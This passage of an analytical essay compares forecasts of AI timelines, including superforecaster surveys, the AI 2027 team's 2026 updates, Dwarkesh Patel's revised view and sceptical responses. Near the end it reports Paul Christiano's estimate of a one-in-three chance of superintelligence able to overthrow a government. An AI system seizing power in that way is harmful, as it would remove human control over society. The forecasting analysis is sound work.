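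The respondents made a large error in a field they knew well, as AI reached high ability in mathematics sooner than they expected. We can't infer from this whether they were also wrong about what would follow more general superintelligence.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that the superforecasters made very inaccurate forecasts of computing power and earned their records by predicting political events in the near future. Those records are good evidence of careful judgement, but weaker evidence of skill at predicting a new technology over several decades.

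The pilot's question remains open until 2029. METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that a threefold acceleration is more likely than the superforecasters thought. The finding is not directly comparable to their forecast, because it concerns progress on well-specified tasks at a single company, while the forecast concerns effective compute.

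### The changing forecasts behind *AI 2027*

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI could automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. The team chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 and that other team members expected it later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

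The group's record gives some reason to take its forecasts seriously. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 held up well, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The group also grades its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

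Their forecasts then became shorter three times in 2026:

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. The time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought, and a new Claude model persuaded Kokotajlo that an automated coder needed a time horizon of only one year, not three.
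- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts slightly shorter. They had come to distrust the time horizon, because nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation of coding, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A company with such AI would do better with no human researchers at all than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

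The November update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's help is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

They combined several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

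| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
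| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on a few months of data from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only the few runs that match a surprising observation. That makes sense if the model is basically right, but the surprise is a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

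An older method extrapolates AI companies' revenue instead of AI's abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, a rate at which it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI, so the project gives this method only some weight.

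### Why Patel changed his mind

In June 2025, Patel published an essay explaining why he did not think AGI was imminent. He considered continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, a huge bottleneck. As late as early 2026, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

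His evidence includes METR's assessment, Anthropic's figures on automation, and OpenAI's report that the heaviest users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

Patel's more original argument is an analogy with mathematics. AI has become extremely good at solving well-defined mathematical problems by combining persistence with knowledge from many fields. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody understands why it works.

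As an example, he describes a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas behind it were already known. A system that continuously connects existing ideas might find many such improvements.

The analogy is a good reason to expect AI to speed up the search for better algorithms, but a weaker reason to expect superintelligence in every field, since many fields have no equivalent of a proof checker or a training score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that today's models are limited in their usefulness at work by their weakness at learning, and that it is naive to think they can already automate all white-collar jobs.

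### Forecasters who expect slower progress

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have reacted too strongly to METR's assessment. The assessment concerns how fast AI improves AI research, but many sceptics accept that AI will automate AI research and doubt only that this will quickly lead to superintelligence. AI might need data from other fields that it cannot collect any faster.

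He also questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. If that had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI, by one model's estimate. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did increase it, because more productive researchers can make better use of experiments.

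Finally, he doubts what staff say about their productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up from AI reached 12-fold in October 2026. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models instead of using GPT-5.2. He estimates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

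This is a strong argument against taking the polls literally, but a weaker one against rapid growth in general, because a company that speeds up by buying more computing power has still sped up, at least while it can afford to keep buying.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI improves itself by many factors of ten within three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think the risk is high enough to need a serious plan.

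In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering work behind large training runs. This would make experiments much easier, but he does not think it would make the models dramatically different in nature.

Other forecasts from November fall between these views or go further than Patel's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

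### Why the groups disagree

Some forecasters reason from how often similar things have happened, and others from a model of how AI could cause something new. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought the two approaches together in 2023 by having eleven people worried about catastrophe from AI debate eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks.

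Both the worried group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most of that difference must come from what they expect to happen after very capable AI arrives, which is also the subject of Pour's claim.

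The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight. Neither group moved much towards the other's view, although the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and understood the opposing case well. One reader suggested that the groups' different ways of reasoning follow from their positions, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain what would cause it.

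Forecasters who rely on history can still disagree about a hundredfold increase. Effective compute has grown far faster than the number of researchers, and forecasters have to decide which of the two is more like intelligence.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. These are nearly the same question, but the combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Even for tasks alone, the median forecast was 17 years away when researchers were asked for the date matching a given probability, and 34 years away when they were asked for the probability at a given date. Surveys may therefore differ by decades even when respondents hold similar beliefs about AI.

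Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often about a shortage of computing power.

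Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises. Neither group is neutral. Companies want to impress investors and tend to attract people who already believe in rapid progress, while academics who take an explosion seriously risk looking like cranks. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample is also small and not random.

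The poor record of AI forecasts was once mainly an argument against short timelines. Participants in the 2022 tournament cited the failed predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others. Since then, forecasts have proved wrong in both directions. AI reached the mathematical milestones decades earlier than predicted, but progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* projected. This record supports wide uncertainty about dates more than it supports either side.

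### Which forecasts bear on the hundredfold threshold?

Only Pour's forecast is about the hundredfold threshold itself. The survey question about technological progress comes closest, because it assumes that AI already does nearly all research. In the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, keeping progress ten times as fast for a decade takes about 620 times as much research effort. Researchers who accept both the argument and that model should therefore expect research labour to pass the threshold easily.

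If the total includes everyone in the world, however, the same increase falls far short of a hundredfold. There are roughly ten million human researchers, so 620 times their effort is equivalent to 6.2 billion people. Adding that to the world's 8 billion people would not double the total.

The tournament's question is much less direct. It would resolve "yes" after a single year of 15% growth, and even ten such years would make the economy only about four times as large. Pour's claim could also be true if the question resolved "no", because AI labour could grow a hundredfold while slow construction, regulation or a lack of useful work held back the economy.

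The pilot measured acceleration, which the hundredfold threshold does not require. If effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, a "yes" would require six years of growth, or a millionfold increase, in two years. Effective compute could therefore grow a hundredfold every two years and the answer would still be "no". Erdil's 10% to 20% is also compatible with a much higher probability for Pour's claim, because Erdil doubts an enormous gain from software alone within three years, while Pour's claim is about a hundredfold gain over ten years from software and chips together.

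Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher or of superintelligence are about when the ten years would start. The claim could be checked by 2040 if Patel is right about superintelligence, but not until 2098 if Pour's median date is right.
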